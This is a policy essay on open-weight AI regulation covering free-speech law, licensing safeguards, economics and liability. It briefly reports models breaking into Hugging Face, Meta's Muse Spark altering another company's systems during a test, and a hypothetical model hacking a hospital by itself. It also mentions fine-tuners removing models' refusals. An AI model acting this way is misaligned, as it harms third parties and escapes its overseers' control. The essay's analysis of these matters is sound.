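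Whether model weights are protected speech depends less on whether people can read them than on whether somebody composed what they express. Nobody reads the numbers in a music file, but somebody composed the song, and a government could hardly ban a protest song by classing the file as instructions for a loudspeaker. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that nobody composes a model's outputs. Developers build the model to answer almost anything, including with facts they don't know and opinions they don't share. Salib (2024) compares a model to a child, whose speech isn't her parents' expression.

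In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) compares developers' choices of training data, model aims and safeguards to an editor's choices. The Supreme Court protected similar choices by social media companies in 2024. Barthold also argues that the public has a right to receive information regardless of who or what produced it. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and that restrictions on them should face the strictest judicial review.

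Comparing a developer to an editor works best when a law targets the developer's choices, for example by banning models that criticize the government. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down such a law. The comparison works less well when a law is meant to prevent hacking and would apply whatever opinions the developer had trained into the model.

The right to receive information is harder to dismiss. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game. He answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That is true of most people, but Hugging Face's security team needed them in July 2026, and so does a scientist who studies a model's internals.

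The legal case for restricting open weights also depends on the kind of danger. A model with the right tools can break into a computer by itself, so a government that restricts it for this reason is plainly regulating what the model does. In biology, the fear is usually that a person will read an explanation and act on it, which brings the restriction closer to censoring information. Salib and colleagues reply that courts already allow limits on speech that is part of a crime or helps foreign terrorists. But those limits generally apply to people who know whom they are helping, while a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone. The legal case may therefore be weaker in biology, where the possible harm is greatest.

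### What the government would have to show

If a court treats weights as a tool with some expressive use, it will probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The restriction must then serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limit expression no more than necessary. Salib and colleagues think a law like SB 1047 would have met this test, because preventing mass deaths is an important interest and the law targeted dangerous abilities, not opinions. They say a regulator that rejected every safety certificate without reading it would fail the test.

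They may be a little too confident about the evidence. Under this test, the Supreme Court has also required the government to show that a harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. A developer could point out that people can already download an equally capable model from China. The estimate of marginal risk would then become evidence in court, and a regulator that had never made one would have trouble defending its rule. For hacking, AISI's measurements would help the government, since they show which abilities a new release would add. There is much less evidence about biological attacks.

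Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle than the First Amendment. Congress would have to create the power to license models, because courts no longer let agencies claim such broad powers under old laws. Ordinary rulemaking may also be too slow for AI.

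### Building safeguards into a licence

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any licensing scheme for them should include First Amendment protections. Such a scheme could survive a later court ruling that weights are speech, while one without the protections might collapse after developers and regulators had relied on it for years.

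The standard list of protections comes from a case about film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions for such a system:

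- The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it does.
- Before a court rules, the censor can only hold the film back briefly, to keep things as they are.
- The court has to give a final decision promptly.

Maryland's film censorship law met none of the *Freedman* conditions. An exhibitor had to sue the board, the film stayed banned while the case was pending, and the law did not require the court to rule promptly. Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance because the city's process took 50 to 57 days and the ordinance did not guarantee a prompt court ruling afterwards. The panel in Bernstein's case applied the same conditions to encryption licensing and found that it failed them too.

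A licensing law for weights could meet these conditions without giving up much safety. For example, the law could give the government 30 days to test a model and then require it to either approve the release or go to court, where a judge would have 14 days to decide. The weights would stay private for at most 44 days. Delay matters more for a model than for most films. If open models catch up with a closed one in four to seven months, Chicago's 57 days would take up between a quarter and a half of that time.

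The burden of proof would be harder to accept, because a government that has to prove danger will lose when the evidence is uncertain. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the government to prove only that a model exceeded a fixed danger threshold in a specified test, after a set amount of hostile fine-tuning. That is much easier than proving before release that someone will use the model to make a weapon, which is nearly impossible. The law would need good evidence for the threshold, but Congress could gather it in advance instead of arguing about it for each model. Judges would also need to hear some evidence in private, since a public trial about a model's knowledge of pathogens could spread the information the government wants to contain.

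The Constitution may not require all of this. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large gatherings in its parks without following *Freedman*, because the rule didn't depend on what people said there. The Court still required clear standards to prevent favouritism. A court might treat a licence based purely on a model's hacking ability the same way, but one based on what a model can explain would look more like film censorship. Vagle's approach doesn't depend on how courts would settle this, and it seems sensible for any bill before Congress that would let the government hold back a release.

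The current federal review has few of these protections. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Calling the system voluntary might not protect it from a legal challenge. In 1963 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a commission "advised" booksellers that certain books were objectionable, because the sellers understood the threat behind the advice. A developer facing an export order would have good reason to make this comparison, though it depends on model weights being speech.

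### Academic freedom and expression in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects research directly. Article 13 says that scientific research must be free of constraint and that academic freedom must be respected. A university that wants to publish a model could therefore rely on Article 13 without first proving that the model's weights are speech. A company that releases weights to attract customers would find it harder to call this research. It would probably rely on Article 11, which protects the freedom to share and receive information.

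Neither right is absolute. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate, which roughly means that the government shouldn't use a heavy restriction where a lighter one would work. A complete ban on sharing a model's weights would be hard to defend if vetted access would reduce the danger enough, but it looks more reasonable if the main danger is that one vetted recipient will leak them. Germany's constitution is stricter. It lists no grounds for limiting research, so only another constitutional value, such as protecting life, can justify a restriction.

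The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, covers academic work under freedom of expression. In *Kula v. Turkey* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a professor whose university had disciplined him for appearing on television without its permission. The court can allow restraints before publication, but it examines them closely.

The European Court of Human Rights' 1991 ruling on *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, is probably the most useful guide for open weights. British courts had ordered newspapers not to print the book's contents. The European court accepted the orders for the period before the book appeared in the United States, but not for the period after, when its contents were no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a government could block the release of weights that add a new danger, but would struggle to justify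 the ban once people could download an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

The dispute over Fouchier's bird flu paper is the closest Europe has come to testing whether a government can require a licence to publish science. His employer challenged the requirement, and a Dutch court upheld it in 2013. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research, but the judges thought the work's aim was too practical to qualify. An appeal court threw out that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether the paper needed a licence.

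The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that studies a model in its own laboratory can rely on this exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption would still apply after the university posted the weights on a public hub, because anyone could then use them for other purposes. Limiting downloads to researchers would support the university's claim to the exemption, but it would make the model less open than other scientists want.

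## Developer freedom, competition and independence

Most people who download a model want to build something with it rather than study it. Developer freedom covers two claims: that people should be free to release what they have built, and that they should be free to change and run what others have released. Moonshot relies on the first when it publishes Kimi's weights, and a hospital relies on the second when it adapts Kimi to summarize its records.

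A restriction can limit the freedom to publish models without limiting the freedom to use them, or the reverse. If Congress barred federal contractors from using Chinese models, every American developer could still publish, but contractors would lose tools they already use. A rule requiring approval for new frontier models could stop a developer from publishing its next model, while everyone else would keep the models already available and fall behind only gradually. A company like Anthropic, which has never released weights, would lose nothing from a ban on publishing them.

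The freedom to change and run models is a freedom from government restriction, and it doesn't oblige developers to publish anything. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without making it available to download. Companies that had built on Llama could keep their copies but had no right to the new model.

### What downstream developers gain

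Lower prices are the most obvious gain. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on wages when it switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), Lindy says its costs fell by about 95 per cent, while the success rate stayed the same and answers were slightly slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and cut its AI spending nearly in half.

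Small price differences matter a lot to a large company. The telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so saving $1 per million tokens across all of them would save it about $16 million a year. AT&T already runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026).

Open models are cheap partly because any company with the hardware can host them, so hosts compete on price. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that most businesses will use open models through such hosts before they run any themselves. A rule that banned public downloads but let approved hosts hold the weights might therefore preserve much of the price advantage, as long as regulators approved enough hosts to keep them competing.

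Lindy's story also exaggerates what a restriction would cost, because closed developers sell cheap models too. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes requests from other companies' software to many models. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token and OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). A customer who lost DeepSeek and moved to GPT-5-Nano would pay nearly three times as much per token. That is a real loss, but the price difference is much smaller than the one between DeepSeek and Claude.

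Estimates of how widely businesses use open models vary with what people count. The table includes spending data from the payments company Ramp, reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026), and a survey of nearly 400 corporate AI leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

| What is counted, 2026 | Open models' share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, July | 36% | Vercel |
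| Spending on the same gateway, July | 8.6% | Vercel |
| US businesses buying AI that pay for a platform serving open models, July | 6.1% | Nolan |
| US companies' spending on models, Menlo survey | 4% | 凤凰网科技 |

Vercel's customers are mostly software teams that can easily switch models, so its figures probably overstate use elsewhere. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open models were still far from the norm in large companies. But spending is a poor measure of what users would lose, because much of the benefit of open models is their low price. In the Menlo survey, 89 per cent of spending on open models went to Chinese ones, so restricting Chinese models alone would affect most of that spending.

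Companies also want to adapt models. Thomson Reuters built its own model from Alibaba's open Qwen and moved document-review work from Claude to it. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, trained Kimi K3 further on legal tasks and says the resulting model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks. Hosted fine-tuning could allow some of this adaptation, but it would leave the customer dependent on a supplier that might launch a competing product. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp that this risk was one reason for testing open models.

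Some work involves data that can't be sent to an outside company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open models for privileged and classified material, and for authorized attacks on clients' systems, which commercial providers' safeguards often block (Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026)). Open models keep data in-house only if the organization runs them itself. A company that uses DeepSeek through an American host still sends its data to that host.

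Finally, nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after Anthropic shut down Fable, and cited the shutdown as proof that American models were unreliable. Z.AI's shares rose 33 per cent, according to The Next Web. It is less clear whether Anthropic's customers lost trust. Daily use recovered quickly when Fable returned to Vercel's gateway in July, although nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Fable had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so few teams could have tried it earlier.

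### The letter and the replies

By July 2026, American officials had considered restricting Chinese open models several times. PPC Land describes one White House plan that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that restrictions would stifle innovation stopped that plan and others, but Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

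In a letter organized by Nvidia and published on 24 July, 77 companies and other organizations opposed broad restrictions. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has many more signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights let organizations build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, create competition among developers, hosts and chip makers, and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They admit that nobody can control weights after release, but think prohibition is the wrong response.

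The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which for biological weapons could mean waiting until after a disaster to introduce them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do little about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Anthropic instead wanted tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less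 capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

Amodei agreed with much of what the signatories said about access, competition and customers' control. They disagreed mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects biology to favour attackers, because someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccination campaign takes years.

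In the Techdirt post *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argued that Anthropic's conditions would take away what makes open models good. Masnick objected mainly to the crackdown on distillation, a technique that helps developers build good models cheaply. If a test catches dangerous abilities no matter how a model acquired them, Masnick reasoned, restricting distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

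This goes too far. Anthropic wants the crackdown mainly to slow the Chinese government's military use of AI, and a test before public release can't do that if the army uses an unreleased model. Chinese developers might also ignore an American test, in which case slower progress would at least give defenders more time. But Masnick is right that the crackdown would help Anthropic commercially, whatever its motives. If distillation explains as little of Kimi's progress as some researchers think, the benefits Anthropic hopes for and the damage Masnick fears would both be smaller.

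Masnick also worries that mandatory tests could become a box-ticking exercise only the largest companies can afford. A $2 million test would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $200 million model but 40 per cent to the cost of a $5 million one. Exempting less capable models would mostly solve this. Mishcon de Reya calls this exemption "the right structure" but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the threshold by themselves.

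Modified models are a harder problem, and Anthropic's statement doesn't address them. Developers uploaded roughly 180 to 210 new versions of Qwen to Hugging Face every day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research. No agency could test each of them, so requiring a test for every version would practically end the freedom to change models. An agency could instead test only the original model for what people could turn it into. That would protect downstream developers, but the original developer would find it harder to get permission to publish, and downstream developers can't modify a model that isn't published.

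### Whether closed developers want to hurt their rivals

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes this as an accusation of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

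Anthropic does have a financial motive. In July it received 65 per cent of the spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 per cent of the tokens. Even its cheapest model cost more than two-thirds of the average price, so customers who want very cheap tokens have to use other models. But a company can profit from a rule that is also justified.

Records of a company's private requests to officials would be better evidence. According to PPC Land, an anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. If documents showed that Anthropic was among those proposing a ban, its claim that it never sought one would be false. But the source, at least as quoted, named no company.

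Anthropic's draft bill is also evidence against the charge that it uses safety as an excuse to restrict open competitors. A company doing that would be expected to propose stricter rules for open models than their abilities justify, but the bill restricted open releases less than the three main bills in Congress. It also made it hard for the government to block any model, which suited Anthropic after the June order against Fable but would be an odd way to attack open competitors. On the public evidence, the charge is weak, though good lobbying records could change that.

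Defenders of open models have commercial interests as well. Coinbase, which signed the letter, saves money by using Chinese models. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026)). A customer who chose open models to avoid depending on one company might therefore get both the models and the chips from Nvidia. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that competition authorities will focus on Nvidia's promise to keep the hub open and neutral between chip makers.

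OpenAI signed too, although Dean Ball, who works there, had called open models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Spending data don't support Ball's fear so far. The four largest frontier laboratories' share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from at least 93 per cent in June to 89 per cent in July, but total spending grew by 37 per cent, so customers spent over a fifth more on these laboratories' models. This could change if Kimi and GLM take over more of the expensive work.

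### What a formal model predicts

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) uses game theory to study how a rule changes a developer's decision to open a model. It assumes that a generalist, such as Meta, owns a base model with performance *α*₀ and chooses its openness *ω*, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public). A specialist, such as a legal software company, then improves the model to performance *α*₁. Before the specialist does so, the two agree on *δ*, which sets the generalist's share of the revenue and has less effect the more open the model is. A regulator sets an openness threshold and penalizes the generalist if the model falls below it.

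The specialist keeps improving the model until further work would cost more than it earns:

*α*₁ = *α*₀ + *ω*(1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)/2

Here *c* is the cost of running the model. If *δ* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, the specialist adds about 0.03 to the model's performance when openness is 0.1, about 0.19 when it is 0.5, and about 0.50 when the model is fully open. The specialist does more of this work when the model is more open because adapting it costs less and the specialist keeps more of the revenue.

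The amount that opening a model adds to its performance doesn't depend on how good the model already was. An increase of 0.19 nearly triples the performance of a weak model at 0.1 but improves a strong model at 5 by less than 4 per cent. The owner of a strong model therefore gains little from opening it and gives up a lot of revenue. This fits developers' tendency to keep their best models closed.

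The effect of a rule depends on how good the base model is. In one of the paper's examples, the generalist earns 0.047 and the specialist 0.049 (in arbitrary units) when the model is weak and there is no rule. By the paper's formulas, a threshold of 0.5 with a small penalty could raise these earnings to about 0.061 and 0.104, if the two agreed on a *δ* of 0.8. With a stronger model, the rule mostly moves money from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too high, the generalist either keeps the model closed and pays the penalty or withdraws it, and both players are worse off.

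Qiu and colleagues study rules that reward openness, such as the EU's exemptions, rather than bans on release, but their formula can be used to estimate roughly what a ban would do. Limiting openness to 0.1 in the example above would cut the specialist's contribution from 0.19 to 0.03. However, they assume that the specialist has no other base model, while a real one could download an older or foreign model. They also leave out harm to outsiders, which they say a regulator must consider. The paper can therefore help predict how a rule would affect the two companies, but it cannot show whether the rule is worth having.

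*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a market with two periods and a competing developer. The customer learns the quirks of the first developer's model, which makes switching harder. When this effect is strong, the developer charges little at first because it expects to keep the customer. A law requiring full openness can make switching so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the customer and charges more from the start. The customer may then do less with the model than without the law, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. A government that wants the benefits of open models should therefore be careful about requiring them, even if it has good reasons not to forbid them.

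### Countries that can't build their own

A country that runs an open model on its own computers can't lose access to it through a foreign government's order, which is how customers worldwide lost Fable in June. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments and universities will never have the money to build frontier models, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They can adapt open models to local languages and laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also says open models "enable sovereignty", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

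Price matters most in poorer countries. Vercel found that open models cost about a seventh as much per token as frontier ones. A health ministry that could pay for 100,000 answers a month from a frontier model could pay for about 700,000 from an open one, if the open model were good enough. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection could run a small model on a laptop. A restriction on frontier weights alone would not affect most of these uses, but a restriction on Chinese models in general could affect many of them if other governments copied it or hubs removed the files.

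This independence has limits. A country still needs chips, which it may have to import under an American licence, and it needs someone, now often a Chinese company, to build the next model. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and widened their lead afterwards. Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months of 2026, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's that year (Fortune (2026)). Downloads are a poor guide to use, and the two counts may not be comparable. Still, a ministry that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models depends on Alibaba, and on the Chinese government, for future versions. It can keep the version it has, which a customer of a hosted model cannot count on.

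Just Security warns that restricting American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. That seems likely, but much of this shift has already happened while American companies were free to publish their models. Restrictions would make it worse, and lifting all of them might not reverse it.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Free release also harms people who had no say in it. Suppose an open model saves businesses $20 million a month and helps criminals do an extra $1 million of damage. The savings far exceed the damage, but the businesses keep them while a hospital hit by ransomware pays for the damage. The hospital could reasonably object even if it agreed that the overall benefit was large.

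Open models also help defenders, as the signatories of the July letter would answer, but they help a rural hospital with no security staff less than a company like Hugging Face, whose security team could use GLM-5.2. Poorer countries may gain the most from free models and also be the least able to resist an attack by someone using one. They had no more say in Moonshot's decision to publish than in Washington's order against Fable.

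Closed models can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, but OpenAI could stop its models and had the money to pay for the damage. Restrictions also burden innocent people, such as a clinic that loses a cheap model because of rules meant to prevent crimes it would never have committed.

The freedom to run and change a model is easier to defend than the freedom to release one. A hospital that adapts a model on its own machines puts few outsiders at risk, and a regulator can hold it responsible for what it does. A developer that publishes weights makes a permanent decision on behalf of everyone the model might affect. That is a weak objection to releasing an ordinary model, since the likely harm is small, but a strong one to releasing a model that would add a serious danger. The hospital still needs to get a model before it can adapt one, so a government that restricts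 release should try to preserve some other way for such users to get access.

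## Who answers for harm when models are shared or withheld

When a model contributes to harm, people can demand three kinds of accountability. Victims want someone to pay for the damage. Researchers and auditors want to check how the model behaves and what its developer knew before release. If a government has restricted the model, people who lost access want officials to explain why.

Keeping a model closed often makes it easier to find someone to pay for harm but harder for outsiders to check the model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face learned whose models they were only because OpenAI came forward. If the attackers had used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, no company could have identified them from its user accounts. But victims of a closed model depend on its provider to tell them what happened. MacCarthy notes that Meta had been selling Muse Spark 1.1 since 9 July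 when it disclosed, on 5 August, that the model had altered another company's systems during a test.

The provider of a closed model controls most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites developers' exclusive access to evidence as one reason for its draft product liability bill for US states. With an open model, a victim's expert could download the weights and test whether the model can carry out the kind of attack that harmed the victim, but the weights contain no record of who used them. The provider of a closed model has those records but might refuse to let the expert test the model without its filters.

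Disclosure laws partly make up for the lack of inspection. California's SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million for each breach of its transparency and reporting rules, but it doesn't help victims get compensation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up liability provisions before passing it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. The FRONTIER Act, whose text the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published in July, would go further by having licensed outsiders assess how the largest developers monitor and reduce risk. But a few licensed assessors can't replace the many scientists who study open weights.

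### One attack, four parties

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights. A small company fine-tunes them to remove the model's refusals and make it better at hacking, and a cloud company hosts the result. A criminal uses the hosted version to lock a hospital's files. The hospital loses $5 million, and a patient suffers lasting injury because treatment comes too late.

| Party | Current US law | SAFE draft's liability clauses | EU rules |
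|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal user | Prison and damages | Probably no change | National criminal and civil law |
| Host | Possibly negligent if it ignored warnings | Probably no change | Mostly national law |
| Fine-tuner | Possibly negligent | Depends on whether it counts as a developer | Possibly liable as a manufacturer, but rarely a "provider" |
| Original developer | Uncertain, and harder to prove | Liable for unintended actions, but perhaps not for this attack | Must meet the AI Act's duties, and may be liable for a defect |

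Under US law, the criminal is the easiest party to hold liable, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes the attack a crime and lets the hospital sue. But collecting damages from the criminal is usually harder than collecting from any other party, since many ransomware gangs work from countries that won't extradite them.

The victims would mainly have to prove negligence against the other three, meaning that the defendant owed them a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the damage. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the causal link, unless the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This exception fits the fine-tuner best, especially if it advertised its version of the model for hacking.

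The host might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. A hub that only stores the file has a reasonable claim to this protection. A host whose own computers generated the attack code has a weaker one, though the law is unsettled.

The original developer would argue that someone else's changes caused the harm. The victims could reply that the developer should have expected people to remove the model's refusals, as they did with gpt-oss. They could also claim that the model was a defective product, but US states differ on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, but that company ran the app itself.

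The patient would have a better chance of winning damages than the hospital, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in such cases. The liability disclaimer in a licence like Apache 2.0 shouldn't defeat either claim, since neither the patient nor the hospital agreed to it.

The SAFE AI Act draft might not change much in this case. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But the criminal intended this attack, and the model did what he asked. The draft would fit better if the fine-tuner had been testing the model on its own network and the model had broken into the hospital by itself.

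Even then, the victims would need to know which company counted as the developer. A draft statute by Dean Ball treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. If Congress used that definition in the SAFE Act, the small company would be liable and the original developer might not be. The Act would also impose civil penalties, but these normally go to the government. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could give victims stronger rights.

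Other proposals in Congress would cover deliberate misuse more directly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' September plan included a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty could settle one of the points victims now have to prove.

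### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers but gives victims no right to compensation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act also doesn't specify who has to comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines fill this gap by treating a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others, which is a third of the Act's general compute threshold in each case.

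Few fine-tuners will come close to the compute threshold. DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, 500,000 times less than the threshold. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case the modifier also takes on the heavier duties.

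This spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. Orrick suggests that providers and licensees divide responsibilities by contract. That works for two companies negotiating a licence, but someone who downloads public weights never negotiates with the developer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses a different test, so the small company in the example could be liable without being a provider under the AI Act. The directive covers software and treats someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's model would probably be exempt, but it's less clear whether the exemption covers weights that a company gives away to attract customers.

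Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it could help the injured patient but not the hospital. It also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which leaves out models published earlier.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to get evidence from developers and prove that their fault caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the hospital would have to rely on national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

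### How far back liability should reach

The main disagreement is over whether the original developer should answer for a modified model. The Future of Life Institute would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else changed the model substantially and in an unforeseeable way. Removing a model's refusals is a foreseeable change, so a developer whose model was altered this way would probably remain responsible. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a bill that makes an exception for harm from any substantial modification, which might free the developer from liability.

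Ball's definition gives developers more certainty, but it could leave victims with a claim against an anonymous account on a model hub. The institute's rule gives victims a defendant with money, but it holds the developer responsible for copies it can't monitor. A fair compromise would make the original developer answer for changes that were cheap and predictable when it released the model, and the fine-tuner for dangerous abilities it added. If the small company spent $200 removing refusals, the developer should have tested for that, but if the company spent $5 million teaching the model new hacking methods, the company should bear most of the blame.

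A second bill from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It classes developing and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. The attack on one hospital would probably be too small to count as catastrophic.

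Strict liability is winning support, but Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work and could curtail open-source development. For example, the open model discussed earlier saves businesses $20 million a month and adds $1 million to the damage criminals do. If its developer earned $500,000 a month from the model and had to pay for all the damage, it would lose money and stop publishing, even though the model left the public much better off overall. A hosted provider could raise its prices to recover the same $1 million from its customers.

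Kahn also thinks strict liability could push AI companies into competing with their customers. A company that has to pay for harm a law firm causes with its model may prefer to sell legal services itself and keep the profit. The threat of a lawsuit also does less to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages. A startup worth $200 million risks losing the same $200 million whether its model causes $1 billion of damage or $10 billion.

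### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control testing and release, hubs control what they check and display about a file, and companies that build products control what data and tools a model can reach. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

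Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He now thinks cars are a better comparison, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses while a general-purpose model has countless uses. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Like the bar, the host in the hospital case would have to answer for ignoring signs of an attack, even though it didn't create the model.

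He would allow governments to block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Fraud and ordinary abuse wouldn't count. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this line, though he expected one to.

The strongest objection to Buytaert's principle is that publishing weights gives up control permanently, so if responsibility ended with control, a developer could escape it by publishing. Buytaert accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting a release. His principle can partly answer the objection, because the developer controlled the decision to publish and should answer for the harm it could have foreseen then.

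It doesn't guarantee that the patient will be compensated, however. A criminal and a small company had the most control over the attack, and both may be unable to pay. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a fund supported by a small tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI would need another source of money, since a free download involves no sale to tax, but a levy on the largest developers could provide it.

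### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from legal claims if it meets certain conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" if they hadn't caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency report. Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency.

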